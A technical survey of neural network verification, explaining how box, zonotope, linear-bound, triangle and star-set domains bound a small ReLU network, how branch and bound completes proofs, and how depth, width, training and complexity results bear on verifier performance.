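# What drives neural network verifier performance: depth, activation smoothness, bound tightness and the choice of abstract domain

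## What a verifier computes and how abstract domains bound a network

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in a given set. A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds constants, and passes every resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Each number a layer outputs is the value of one neuron.

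Nobody can write down what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so a network that does this cannot be proved fully correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that researchers instead verify narrower properties that they can state exactly. For example, an image classifier should not change its answer when a few pixels change slightly, and a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Testing cannot establish even these properties, because there are too many possible inputs. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing only two values per pixel already yields 2^784 images (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). A verifier is a program that analyses the whole set of inputs at once.

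### Instances, answers and guarantees

A verifier's unit of work is the instance, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network, a property specification and a time limit. The specification gives a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. One network can appear in hundreds of instances, which may differ in difficulty. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) stresses that difficulty depends on how large a perturbation the input set allows as well as on the size of the network.

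The most studied property is local robustness: every input within a distance ε of a reference input x0 receives the same class. Distance usually means the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the input set a box around x0. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the question as a minimisation. For the reference class c and any other class k, let

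M(c, k) = the minimum of f_c(x) − f_k(x) over all x within ε of x0,

where f_c and f_k are the two scores. The network is locally robust at x0 if M(c, k) is positive for every k other than c. With ten classes that makes nine minima. Other properties reduce to the same form. Bunel and colleagues append extra layers to the network, in which a linear inequality becomes a final layer with one output, an "and" becomes a minimum and an "or" becomes a maximum. The property then holds exactly when the smallest value of a single number is positive.

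A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample (an input in the set whose output breaks the condition), or leave the instance undecided because time ran out or the method was too coarse. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, even if it leaves many instances undecided, and complete if it decides every instance correctly given enough time. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues run, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150 points.

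Complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and all the complete methods that Li and colleagues survey take exponential time in the worst case. Most proofs of soundness assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The same survey reports that two research teams found complete verifiers to be unsound under floating-point arithmetic, and that an adversary can exploit the errors to make the verifier return a wrong result.

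Finding the exact minimum is hard, but finding a number below it is easy, and a positive lower bound is enough for a proof. A verifier can compute such a bound using an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes or constraints used to enclose all the values that a layer can take. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The verifier encloses the input set in a shape from the family, then applies a rule for each layer that returns a new shape. The rule is sound if the new shape contains every value that the layer can produce from the old one. If the last shape lies entirely within the allowed outputs, the property holds. If it doesn't, either the property is false or the shape is too big, and the verifier cannot determine which.

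### A two-neuron example and the box domain

A small network is enough to show how the domains differ. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

These are the first layers of the running example Singh and colleagues use to introduce their method. The inputs to the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The sum of the two ReLUs, y, equals the largest of 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. That is the largest of 0, x1 + |x2| and 2·x1, so the true range of y is 0 to 2. It reaches 2 whenever x1 = 1, whatever x2 is.

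The box domain keeps one interval per neuron and no relation between neurons. Propagating these intervals through a network is called interval bound propagation (IBP). To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, IBP multiplies positive weights by their inputs' upper bounds and negative weights by their inputs' lower bounds, then adds the results. The lower bound swaps the two. A ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero. Here z1 and z2 both get [−2, 2], h1 and h2 both get [0, 2], and y gets [0, 4].

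The value 4 would require both z1 and z2 to equal 2, and therefore x1 = 2, which is outside the input set. The ReLUs do not cause all of this error. Without them, z1 + z2 equals 2·x1 and lies in [−2, 2], but adding the two intervals gives [−4, 4] because the box does not record that both neurons depend on the same x1. Yang and colleagues show the same effect with the same pair of sums on inputs between 0 and 1, where intervals give [−1, 3] and the true range is [0, 2].

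The ReLU adds its own difficulty when the computed interval [l, u] for its input satisfies l < 0 < u. The neuron is then unstable, meaning its phase (active or inactive) is undecided. If the interval lies wholly above zero, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if it lies wholly below, the output is zero. In both of these cases the ReLU acts as a linear function, and the domains described below lose no precision on it. Both neurons of the example are unstable, but they would be stable on a smaller input set. If x1 ranged over [0.25, 0.75] and x2 over [−0.25, 0.25], both ReLU inputs would stay between 0 and 1, and the network would reduce to y = 2·x1. A domain that keeps linear relations would then return the exact range [0.5, 1.5], while the box would still return [0, 2].

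### Zonotopes and linear bounds

In the zonotope domain each neuron is a linear expression in shared noise terms, every one of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced the usual version, DeepZ. Weighted sums are exact, because linear expressions add up term by term and shared terms can cancel. At an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u], DeepZ replaces the output by

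λ·z + μ + μ·e, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new noise term. Drawn in the plane with z across and the output up, this is a parallelogram that contains the bent ReLU curve, and the slope λ is the one that makes its area smallest.

For the example, set x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. With l = −2 and u = 2 the rule gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, so

h1 = 0.5(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3 and h2 = 0.5(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4.

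In the sum the e2 terms cancel, leaving y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which ranges over [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound gets worse because the parallelogram dips below zero where the ReLU does not. A zonotope is therefore not always better than a box. Here it proves that y stays below 3.5, which the box cannot, but fails to prove that y stays above −0.5, which the box can.

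Two groups removed the restriction to parallel edges at about the same time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, call their method CROWN, and the 2019 paper by Singh and colleagues calls its own DeepPoly. In both, each neuron gets one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. For an unstable ReLU these are

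a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any slope a between 0 and 1.

To bound a later quantity, the verifier substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the inputs. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line wherever a neuron has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. The maximum of the resulting linear function over the input box has a closed formula.

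In the example, the upper lines are h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1. Their sum is 0.5(z1 + z2) + 2, which equals x1 + 2 and is at most 3. With lower slope a = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound is 0, so DeepPoly returns [0, 3]. If the verifier had stopped at the intervals for h1 and h2 instead of substituting back to the inputs, the upper bound would have been 4 again.

Substitution helps even more when the property compares two outputs. The full example of Singh and colleagues has two more layers and ends in two scores, with ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. The ranges overlap, and subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound of −1 on the difference. If the verifier instead treats the difference as one more neuron and substitutes backwards from there, the lower bound is 1, which proves the classification.

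DeepPoly and CROWN choose the lower slope by a heuristic, taking 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. On the interval [−2, 2] the two areas are equal. DeepPoly then takes slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 0 on y, while the adaptive rule of Zhang and colleagues takes slope 1, which gives −2. If both neurons use the same slope a, the bound is −2a, so a slope of 0.5 gives −1, the same as the zonotope. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that DeepZ and an earlier method called Fast-Lin use parallel lines, while CROWN and DeepPoly do not require the lines to be parallel. Zhang and colleagues tested two fully connected networks, one for MNIST and a larger one for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. They certified perturbations 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did, in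 less than twice the running time in most of the comparisons.

DeepPoly keeps only one of the true ReLU's two lower bounds, 0 and z, to limit the number of bounds it has to track. If it kept both, a weighted sum of p unstable neurons with positive weights would have 2^p lower bounds, one for each combination, and the number would keep multiplying through the layers.

Smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid fit the same scheme with different lines. Both curves bend upwards left of zero and downwards right of it. If the input interval lies on one side of zero, CROWN uses the chord between the end points as one bound and a tangent as the other. If the interval contains zero, each bound is a line through one end point that is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero, and CROWN finds the tangent point by binary search. DeepPoly avoids the search by using the smaller of the slopes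 at the two end points, which is sound but can give loose bounds. For tanh on [−2, 2], that slope is about 0.07, so both lines are nearly flat.

### Triangles, star sets and joint enclosures

Keeping both lower bounds together with the upper line gives the triangle relaxation,

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU over an interval. The verifier can no longer substitute its way back. It has to hand all the inequalities to a linear programming solver, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. For the example the solver returns [0, 3]. The maximum of 3 occurs, among other places, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where z1 = z2 = 1 and the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5 although the true values are 1.

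So the triangle gives no tighter a bound than DeepPoly here, even though it has half the area. On [−2, 2], the box covers an area of 8 in the plane of input and output and gives a range for y of width 4. The parallelogram has an area of 4 and gives a width of 4, DeepPoly's enclosure has an area of 4 and gives a width of 3, and the triangle has an area of 2 and also gives a width of 3. The area at one neuron is therefore a poor guide to the bound at the output. In larger networks the triangle is often tighter than DeepPoly, but Salman and colleagues prove that no method that encloses each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input z, can give tighter bounds than the triangle.

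A verifier can use star sets to do similar computations layer by layer. A star set contains all points c + V·a, where c is a centre, V is a matrix and a is a vector of variables that meets a set of linear constraints. A weighted sum changes only c and V, and restricting the set to one side of a ReLU's threshold only adds a constraint. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the weighted sum takes less computation on a star set than on a polytope stored as a list of inequalities. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool built on star sets, gives the same reason for using them.

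Star analysis has an exact and an approximate version. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes the exact version for images. The verifier splits the set in two at every undecided ReLU, sets the coordinate to zero on the negative side and leaves it unchanged on the positive side. In the example, this produces four stars, on which y equals 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and zero. The union of their ranges is the true range, [0, 2]. The approximate version keeps a single star and adds one new variable per undecided ReLU, constrained by the triangle. For this network it gives [0, 3] again. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a third, "relaxed" version with a parameter that makes the enclosure looser still. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on ACAS Xu, a family of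 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, exact star analysis ran on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, an early complete solver, and approximate analysis about 118 times faster.

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several neurons jointly. In the example, the tightest joint enclosure is the smallest convex set that contains every true combination of x1, x2, h1 and h2. All those combinations satisfy h1 + h2 ≤ 2, and a linear inequality that holds for a set of points also holds on their convex hull, so the upper bound drops to exactly 2. This improvement depends on accounting for the fact that z1 and z2 are computed from the same inputs. If the verifier let z1 and z2 vary independently over [−2, 2], the joint enclosure would reduce to the two separate triangles and the bound would return to 3. Li and colleagues describe two multi-neuron methods, k-ReLU and PRIMA, that take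 small groups of neurons at a time because the full enclosure can need exponentially many inequalities.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives another way to get tighter bounds than the triangle. It still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it relates the neuron's output to the individual inputs of its weighted sum, while the triangle uses only the sum. The example shows why this can help. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 can never exceed 1 + x2, and h2 can never exceed 1 − x2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2.

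The computation figures in the table are worst-case orders of growth for a network of L layers with w neurons each. Li and colleagues give the figures for the box, the zonotope and the multi-neuron forms. Zhang and colleagues give the figure for DeepPoly/CROWN, which has a second factor of L because they count the work of bounding every hidden layer before the last one.

| Enclosure | Range found for y (true range [0, 2]) | Rough cost |
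|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 4] | L·w² |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [−1, 3] | L·w³ |
| DeepPoly/CROWN, lower slopes 0 | [0, 3] | L²·w³ |
| Triangle relaxation | [0, 3] | polynomial, but many linear programs |
| Approximate star set | [0, 3] | linear programs, with one new variable per unstable neuron |
| Exact star set | [0, 2] | up to 2^N stars for N unstable neurons |
| Joint hull of both neurons | [0, 2] | from L·w³ to exponential, depending on how many constraints are kept |

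In practice, linear programming takes much longer than substitution. Zhang and colleagues used substitution to bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Li and colleagues report that solving the triangle relaxation in full, with a linear program for each neuron's bounds, takes several hours to several days for one instance on a typical CIFAR-10 network.

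### Branch and bound

When the bounds leave an instance undecided, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the instance into cases and bounds each one separately. Bunel and colleagues show that several earlier complete solvers, Reluplex among them, are special cases of this method, and that any such method is defined by three choices: how to compute bounds, how to split, and which open case to process next. A case closes when its bound proves the property there. A counterexample in any case refutes the property and ends the search.

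Suppose we want to prove that y < 2.5. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation both give an upper bound of 3, which is too high to prove this, so the verifier splits on the phase of the first neuron.

If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2. This case closes at once.

If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2 exactly, but h2 is still unstable. This half contains the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so x1 − x2 still ranges from −2 to 2. The upper line for h2 gives y ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which equals 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. The split has not improved the bound on this side, so the verifier has to split again, on the second neuron. Where x1 − x2 ≤ 0, h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2. Where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, y = 2·x1. Both are at most 2, so the property holds in all three final cases and is proved.

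Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the network is linear on the remaining piece, and a linear program can verify that piece exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but it can take exponential time because N unstable neurons allow up to 2^N pieces. Good bounds reduce the number of pieces to check by closing cases early. In this example, they closed the first half without splitting the second neuron. Smooth activations have no phases to fix. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound, can still split the input intervals of these neurons, but no finite number of splits makes the network exactly linear.

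The verifier can also split the input set. In the example, halving the range of x1 gives upper bounds of about 1.33 for the lower half and 2.67 for the upper half. Splitting the upper half again gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof, again with three cases. Halving the range of x2 first would have left a bound of 2.67 on both halves. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate on large networks, where inputs are only a small fraction of the places to split.

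### Three measures of performance and four explanations

"Performance" can mean three things in this literature, and improving one does not always improve the others. The first is the number of instances solved within the time limit, which is what competitions count; Ladner and colleagues award no bonus for speed. The second is running time, which under branch and bound is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time taken to bound one. The third is bound tightness, which is how close a computed bound comes to the true minimum or maximum. The true value is usually unknown for networks of realistic size, so researchers use a substitute. Zhang and colleagues search for the largest ε that their bounds can certify, and Salman and colleagues compare such a certified ε with the smallest one at which an attack finds a misclassified input.

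The example shows that the measures do not always improve together. Going from the box to DeepPoly tightens the upper bound from 4 to 3, which is enough to prove y < 3.5 but not enough alone to prove y < 2.5. The triangle takes more computation than DeepPoly and solves the same instances. Joint enclosure proves y < 2.5 with a single bound that is slow to compute, while branch and bound proves it with several faster ones. Which method is faster on a real network has to be tested.

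Researchers have given four explanations of why some instances finish in a second and others never finish. The first is depth, because each layer adds its own over-approximation to that of earlier layers, which makes deeper networks harder to verify. The second is the shape of the activation function, since a smooth curve and a ReLU need different enclosures and lose precision in different ways. The third is that loose bounds are the main obstacle in any network, and that tighter relaxations would solve instances that are now undecided. The fourth is training, because the learned weights and the property together determine how many neurons are unstable, and that number can differ enormously between two networks with identical architectures.

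## The case that depth limits verifiers

The depth explanation is that error accumulates as a verifier encloses each layer's values in a shape from its abstract domain. The shape usually includes points that the layer can never produce. The verifier has to treat those extra points as possible inputs to the next layer, so the old error carries over and the next shape adds more. If this happens at every layer, the last shape in a deep network can be far larger than the true set of outputs, and the verifier fails to prove properties that hold.

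*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) illustrates the effect with a small classifier whose two inputs lie between −1 and 1. After the first linear layer and its ReLUs, the IBP box is still the smallest box that contains all the true values, though it already includes many other points. After one more linear layer, it is larger than necessary. Proving robustness here means showing that the difference between two scores stays below zero. The true maximum of that difference is −0.3, but IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6, so the proof fails.

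### Error growth through linear layers

The growth can be calculated exactly for a deep linear network, which has weight matrices but no activation functions. Take a box with centre c and radius δ, where the radius is half the width in each coordinate. The i-th output of a layer is the sum of W_ij·x_j plus a constant. Each x_j can differ from its centre by up to δ_j in either direction, so the output can differ from its own centre by up to the sum of |W_ij|·δ_j. The new radius is therefore |W|·δ, where |W| is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For L layers and an input radius of ε in every coordinate, this gives

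IBP radius = |W_L| · … · |W_2| · |W_1| · ε

exact radius = |W_L · … · W_2 · W_1| · ε.

The two formulas differ only in whether absolute values are taken before or after multiplication. Suppose an input reaches an output along two paths, and the weights multiply to 0.5 along one and −0.5 along the other. The two cancel in the exact formula, while IBP adds their absolute values to get 1. Mao and colleagues define tightness, τ, as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. The IBP bounds are exact when τ = 1 and useless when τ is near 0.

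Rotations of the plane make the difference easy to see. Let every layer turn its input by 45 degrees:

z1 = (x1 − x2)/√2, z2 = (x1 + x2)/√2.

Every entry of |W| is 1/√2, so each layer multiplies the IBP radius by √2. But each layer only rotates the true set, so if that set starts as the square with both inputs between −1 and 1, it becomes a diamond after one layer and the same square again after two.

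| Layers | True set | Exact radius | IBP radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | square | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | square | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | square | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | square | 1 | 32 |

After ten layers, the true set is the same as the input set, but the box is 32 times too wide in each direction. The zonotope domain avoids this error. Starting from x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the first layer gives (e1 − e2)/√2 and (e1 + e2)/√2. In the second layer, the shared terms cancel, leaving −e2 and e1. After ten layers the expressions are again −e2 and e1, with the exact range [−1, 1].

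This loss builds up with depth only in networks where weights of opposite sign cancel, because the box loses that cancellation at each layer. If each layer rotated the square by 90 degrees instead, |W| would swap the two coordinates and IBP would stay exact at any depth. IBP is also exact for every linear network with no negative weights. Multiplying the ten 45-degree matrices together beforehand would give a single layer that computes the same function, and on that layer IBP returns a radius of 1.

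### How unstable ReLUs bring error back

A zonotope loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, where DeepZ adds a new noise term with coefficient μ. This term is independent of the original noise terms, so they cannot cancel it. Later linear layers carry it forward without loss, and if their combined matrix is M, it widens the outputs by |M| times μ.

If a ReLU follows each coordinate of the first rotation, the second coordinate of the second rotation is exactly half the output y of the two-neuron network in the previous section. This coordinate's true range is [0, 1], but the zonotope gives [−0.5, 1.5]. Another ReLU applied to it should cause no error, because its input is never negative and passes through unchanged. But the computed interval includes negative values, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and adds a further noise term with μ of about 0.19.

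This is the strongest version of the depth argument, because it applies to precise domains as well as to the box. Error from early layers widens the intervals at later layers, wider intervals make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds more error. This process starts only when some neurons are unstable. If the input set is small enough to leave every ReLU stable, the zonotope and DeepPoly are exact for a network of any depth. According to Mao and colleagues, only about 1 percent of neurons are unstable in the networks and perturbation sizes that researchers typically consider. That figure doesn't measure how much error those neurons add, but it does mean that the verifier can treat most layers of such a network as mostly linear.

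### Width, depth and training

How fast does the box lose precision in a network that nobody designed to be a bad case? Mao and colleagues answer this for linear networks with random weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, as they are before training starts. With two layers and d neurons between them, the expected tightness is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

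where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This is close to 1.25/√d. The reason is that d terms with random signs add up to something of order √d, while their absolute values add up to something of order d. For d = 500, the width of the second-to-last layer of a popular seven-layer convolutional network, tightness is about 0.056.

For a network with L layers, the narrowest having d neurons, expected tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. Tightness therefore falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Doubling the width from 500 to 1,000 multiplies τ by about 0.71, whereas adding two layers multiplies the bound by 0.056. At ten layers of width 500, the bound is below one in a million. Starting from smaller random weights does not help, because it shrinks both radii by the same factor.

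ReLU networks are harder to analyse because the exact radius is intractable to compute. Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness on an infinitesimal input box, where no ReLU changes phase and the network is linear. They compared this measure with exact values on a small three-layer convolutional network for MNIST, trained for perturbations of 0.05. The mean relative error was under 0.5 percent for perturbations up to 0.05 and reached 2.2 percent at 0.1. For a random two-layer ReLU network, the expected tightness is √2·τ(d), slightly better than in the linear case. When they varied the width and depth of the seven-layer design, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted, in both linear and ReLU networks.

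Training can completely change the results found for untrained networks, and only trained networks need verifying. IBP training minimises a worst-case loss computed from the IBP bounds. Under two technical assumptions about linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that the additional gradient from this loss points towards higher tightness. They also compared training methods on one four-layer convolutional architecture for CIFAR-10, using a mix of networks they trained and published results. PGD training uses attacks to find high-loss inputs and computes no bounds. COLT uses bounds other than IBP, IBP-R adds an IBP penalty with a very small weight, and SABR applies IBP to a small part of the input box.

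| Training method | Tightness, ε = 2/255 | Tightness, ε = 8/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Depth is the same in every row, yet tightness at the smaller perturbation varies 800-fold. High tightness also restricts the weights. Box bounds on a two-layer linear network are exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign. In a network with no zero weights and d inputs and outputs, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix free to choose, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. A 45-degree rotation, which has three positive entries and one negative, cannot meet this condition,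 and more layers make the condition stricter. The IBP-trained network has the tightest box bounds in the table but the lowest score on both accuracy measures, so loose box bounds were not what limited certification at ε = 2/255.

Depth still matters after IBP training, but its effect is less simple than before training. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Tightness was high in the shallow networks, fell to a minimum at 7 layers and then rose again. The share of training images that IBP could certify rose up to 7 layers and then dropped. They interpret this as regularisation, in which training can keep the deepest networks' bounds usable only by restricting the weights so heavily that the networks fit their data less well. On this evidence, the deepest networks lose accuracy rather than tightness.

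Extra width helped more than extra depth. The certified share kept rising as width grew from half to 16 times the standard, with diminishing returns. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, wider networks had higher certified accuracy in all but one comparison, usually by about one percentage point or less. Part of the explanation is that narrow layers loosen box bounds. If a linear network compresses high-dimensional data through k neurons and reconstructs it, IBP makes the box about 0.64·k times wider, while even the best possible box grows in proportion to √k. For k = 100, the IBP box becomes roughly 64 times wider and the best possible box roughly 8 times wider.

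### Linear bounds and the configuration of the network

These results concern the box, the least precise domain, but most modern verifiers use linear bounds. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, studies how the gap between linear bounds and the true minimum depends on the weights, the layer sizes, the number of layers and the choice of bounding lines. The analysis uses IBP-Lin, an algorithm that covers both IBP and CROWN-style methods. At each layer, IBP-Lin computes one interval with IBP and another by substituting linear bounds back through some number of earlier layers, then keeps the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound. It works for any non-decreasing activation function, including ReLU and the sigmoid.

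The rotation example shows why the number of layers substituted at a time matters. Substituting one layer at a time is plain IBP, which gives the 32-fold growth. Substituting two at a time removes the growth, because two rotations make a quarter turn, for which the box is exact. A deeper network therefore need not have looser bounds if the verifier substitutes back through enough layers, but doing so takes time. The running time of DeepPoly and CROWN grows with the square of the number of layers.

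Tang concludes that tightness "can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained networks". This only partly supports the claim that depth limits verifiers, because the number of layers is just one part of the configuration. The weights determine whether an error grows or shrinks on its way to the output. For instance, if the absolute weights in each row of a layer sum to less than one, the layer shrinks incoming errors, so a network made of such layers dampens early errors however deep it is.

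### The complexity of deep, narrow networks

Besides the argument from bound error, there is one from complexity theory that applies to every complete verifier, whatever abstract domain it uses. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but the usual proofs use one neuron for each variable of a logic problem, so the network gets wider as the problem grows. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where width is fixed and only depth can grow.

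Verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and just four neurons per layer. The proof translates 3-SAT into such a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause joins three statements of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false" with "or".

The whole assignment has to fit into one number. The proof encodes it in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, 7/16 is 0.13 in base 4 and means "first variable true, second false". Binary digits would not work because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, and the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. When only 1 and 3 are allowed, the numbers starting with 1 and those starting with 3 lie in separate intervals, and a continuous function can change value in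 the gap between them.

Successive layers then process the number one digit at a time, like the steps of a program. They extract the leading digit, check whether it satisfies the current clause, and shift the remaining digits one place to the left by multiplying by 4. One neuron holds the number, one records which clauses have failed, and one does the arithmetic. For m clauses and n variables, the depth is proportional to m·n.

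Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode any assignment, but a verifier has to cover them too. The proof filters them out with a function F that equals 4x − 1 from 1/4 up to 1/2, 4x − 3 from 3/4 to 1, and 1 everywhere else. Applying F n times gives zero only on the 2^n valid codes. For example, 7/16 maps to 3/4 and then to 0, while 0.3 maps to 0.2 and then to 1, where it stays. F has jumps, so the network uses a continuous version with steep ramps, plus extra layers that repair the few false zeros this creates. The fourth neuron carries the result of this test to the end of the network. The final output is zero for some input if the formula can be satisfied, and at least 1/2 for every input if it cannot.

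The problem can be solved in polynomial time at width 1, because a network with one neuron per layer computes a monotone function with at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, and a verifier can check each one. Bournez and colleagues leave widths 2 and 3 open for arbitrary inputs, but conjecture that the problem is already hard at width 2.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, go further by applying one fixed width-4 block repeatedly, as happens when a neural controller runs in a loop. Deciding whether the block can reach a given set of values within T steps is NP-complete if the size of the problem counts every step. If T is instead written in digits, so that a short number can stand for billions of steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, a class in which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. With no limit on T, it is undecidable. With two more neurons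 of width, the NP-completeness result also holds for tanh, the sigmoid and other smooth activations, in a version of the problem that allows a small tolerance. The paper concludes that depth, or the number of steps, determines how hard certification is, and that width does not.

This conclusion is too strong for ordinary networks. A feedforward network's description lists every layer, so depth already counts toward the problem's size, and verification stays within NP regardless of the number of layers. The higher levels apply only to short descriptions of enormously deep computations. The paper also cautions that its worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Its networks multiply differences by 4 at every shift, and according to the paper, networks that never enlarge differences should escape the hardest cases.

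### Hardness with a single hidden layer

If depth were necessary for hardness, shallow networks would be easy to verify. They are not. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes 3-SAT in a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Each variable is an input x_i between 0 and 1. A statement that the variable is true has the value x_i, and a statement that it is false has the value 1 − x_i. Three of the ReLUs compute

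ReLU(value − 1/2), with output weight 2/3,

one for each statement in the clause. The fourth computes

ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3), with output weight −1.

Suppose all inputs are 0 or 1 and t of the three statements hold. The first three neurons contribute t/3 in total. The fourth subtracts (t − 1)/3 if t is at least 1, and nothing otherwise. A satisfied clause therefore adds 1/3 to the output however many of its statements hold, and a failed clause adds 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so inputs between 0 and 1 cannot raise the maximum. With every input at 1/2, for example, each clause contributes −1/6. With m clauses, the maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the fewest clauses an assignment can leave unsatisfied. A verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches m/3 can therefore solve the 3-SAT problem.

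Soltanalian tests whether such a network is hard to verify only because its weights are precisely chosen, by adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to every weight and constant. The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied. The noise then changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). No exact verifier can have an expected running time that is polynomial on all such noisy networks, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The theorem covers noise around the worst possible starting network, so it does not show how hard typical trained networks are.

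The NP-hardness results above do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how an AI system at OpenAI refuted the conjecture in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The results above still stand, and whether P equals NP remains open, but any lower bound for verification that assumed the hypothesis is no longer justified by it.

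Shallow 3-SAT networks are also used to test verifiers in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 if the formula is satisfied. The second output is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the specification rules out such inputs. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers. The largest formulas, with 100 variables and 500 clauses, need only 700 hidden neurons.

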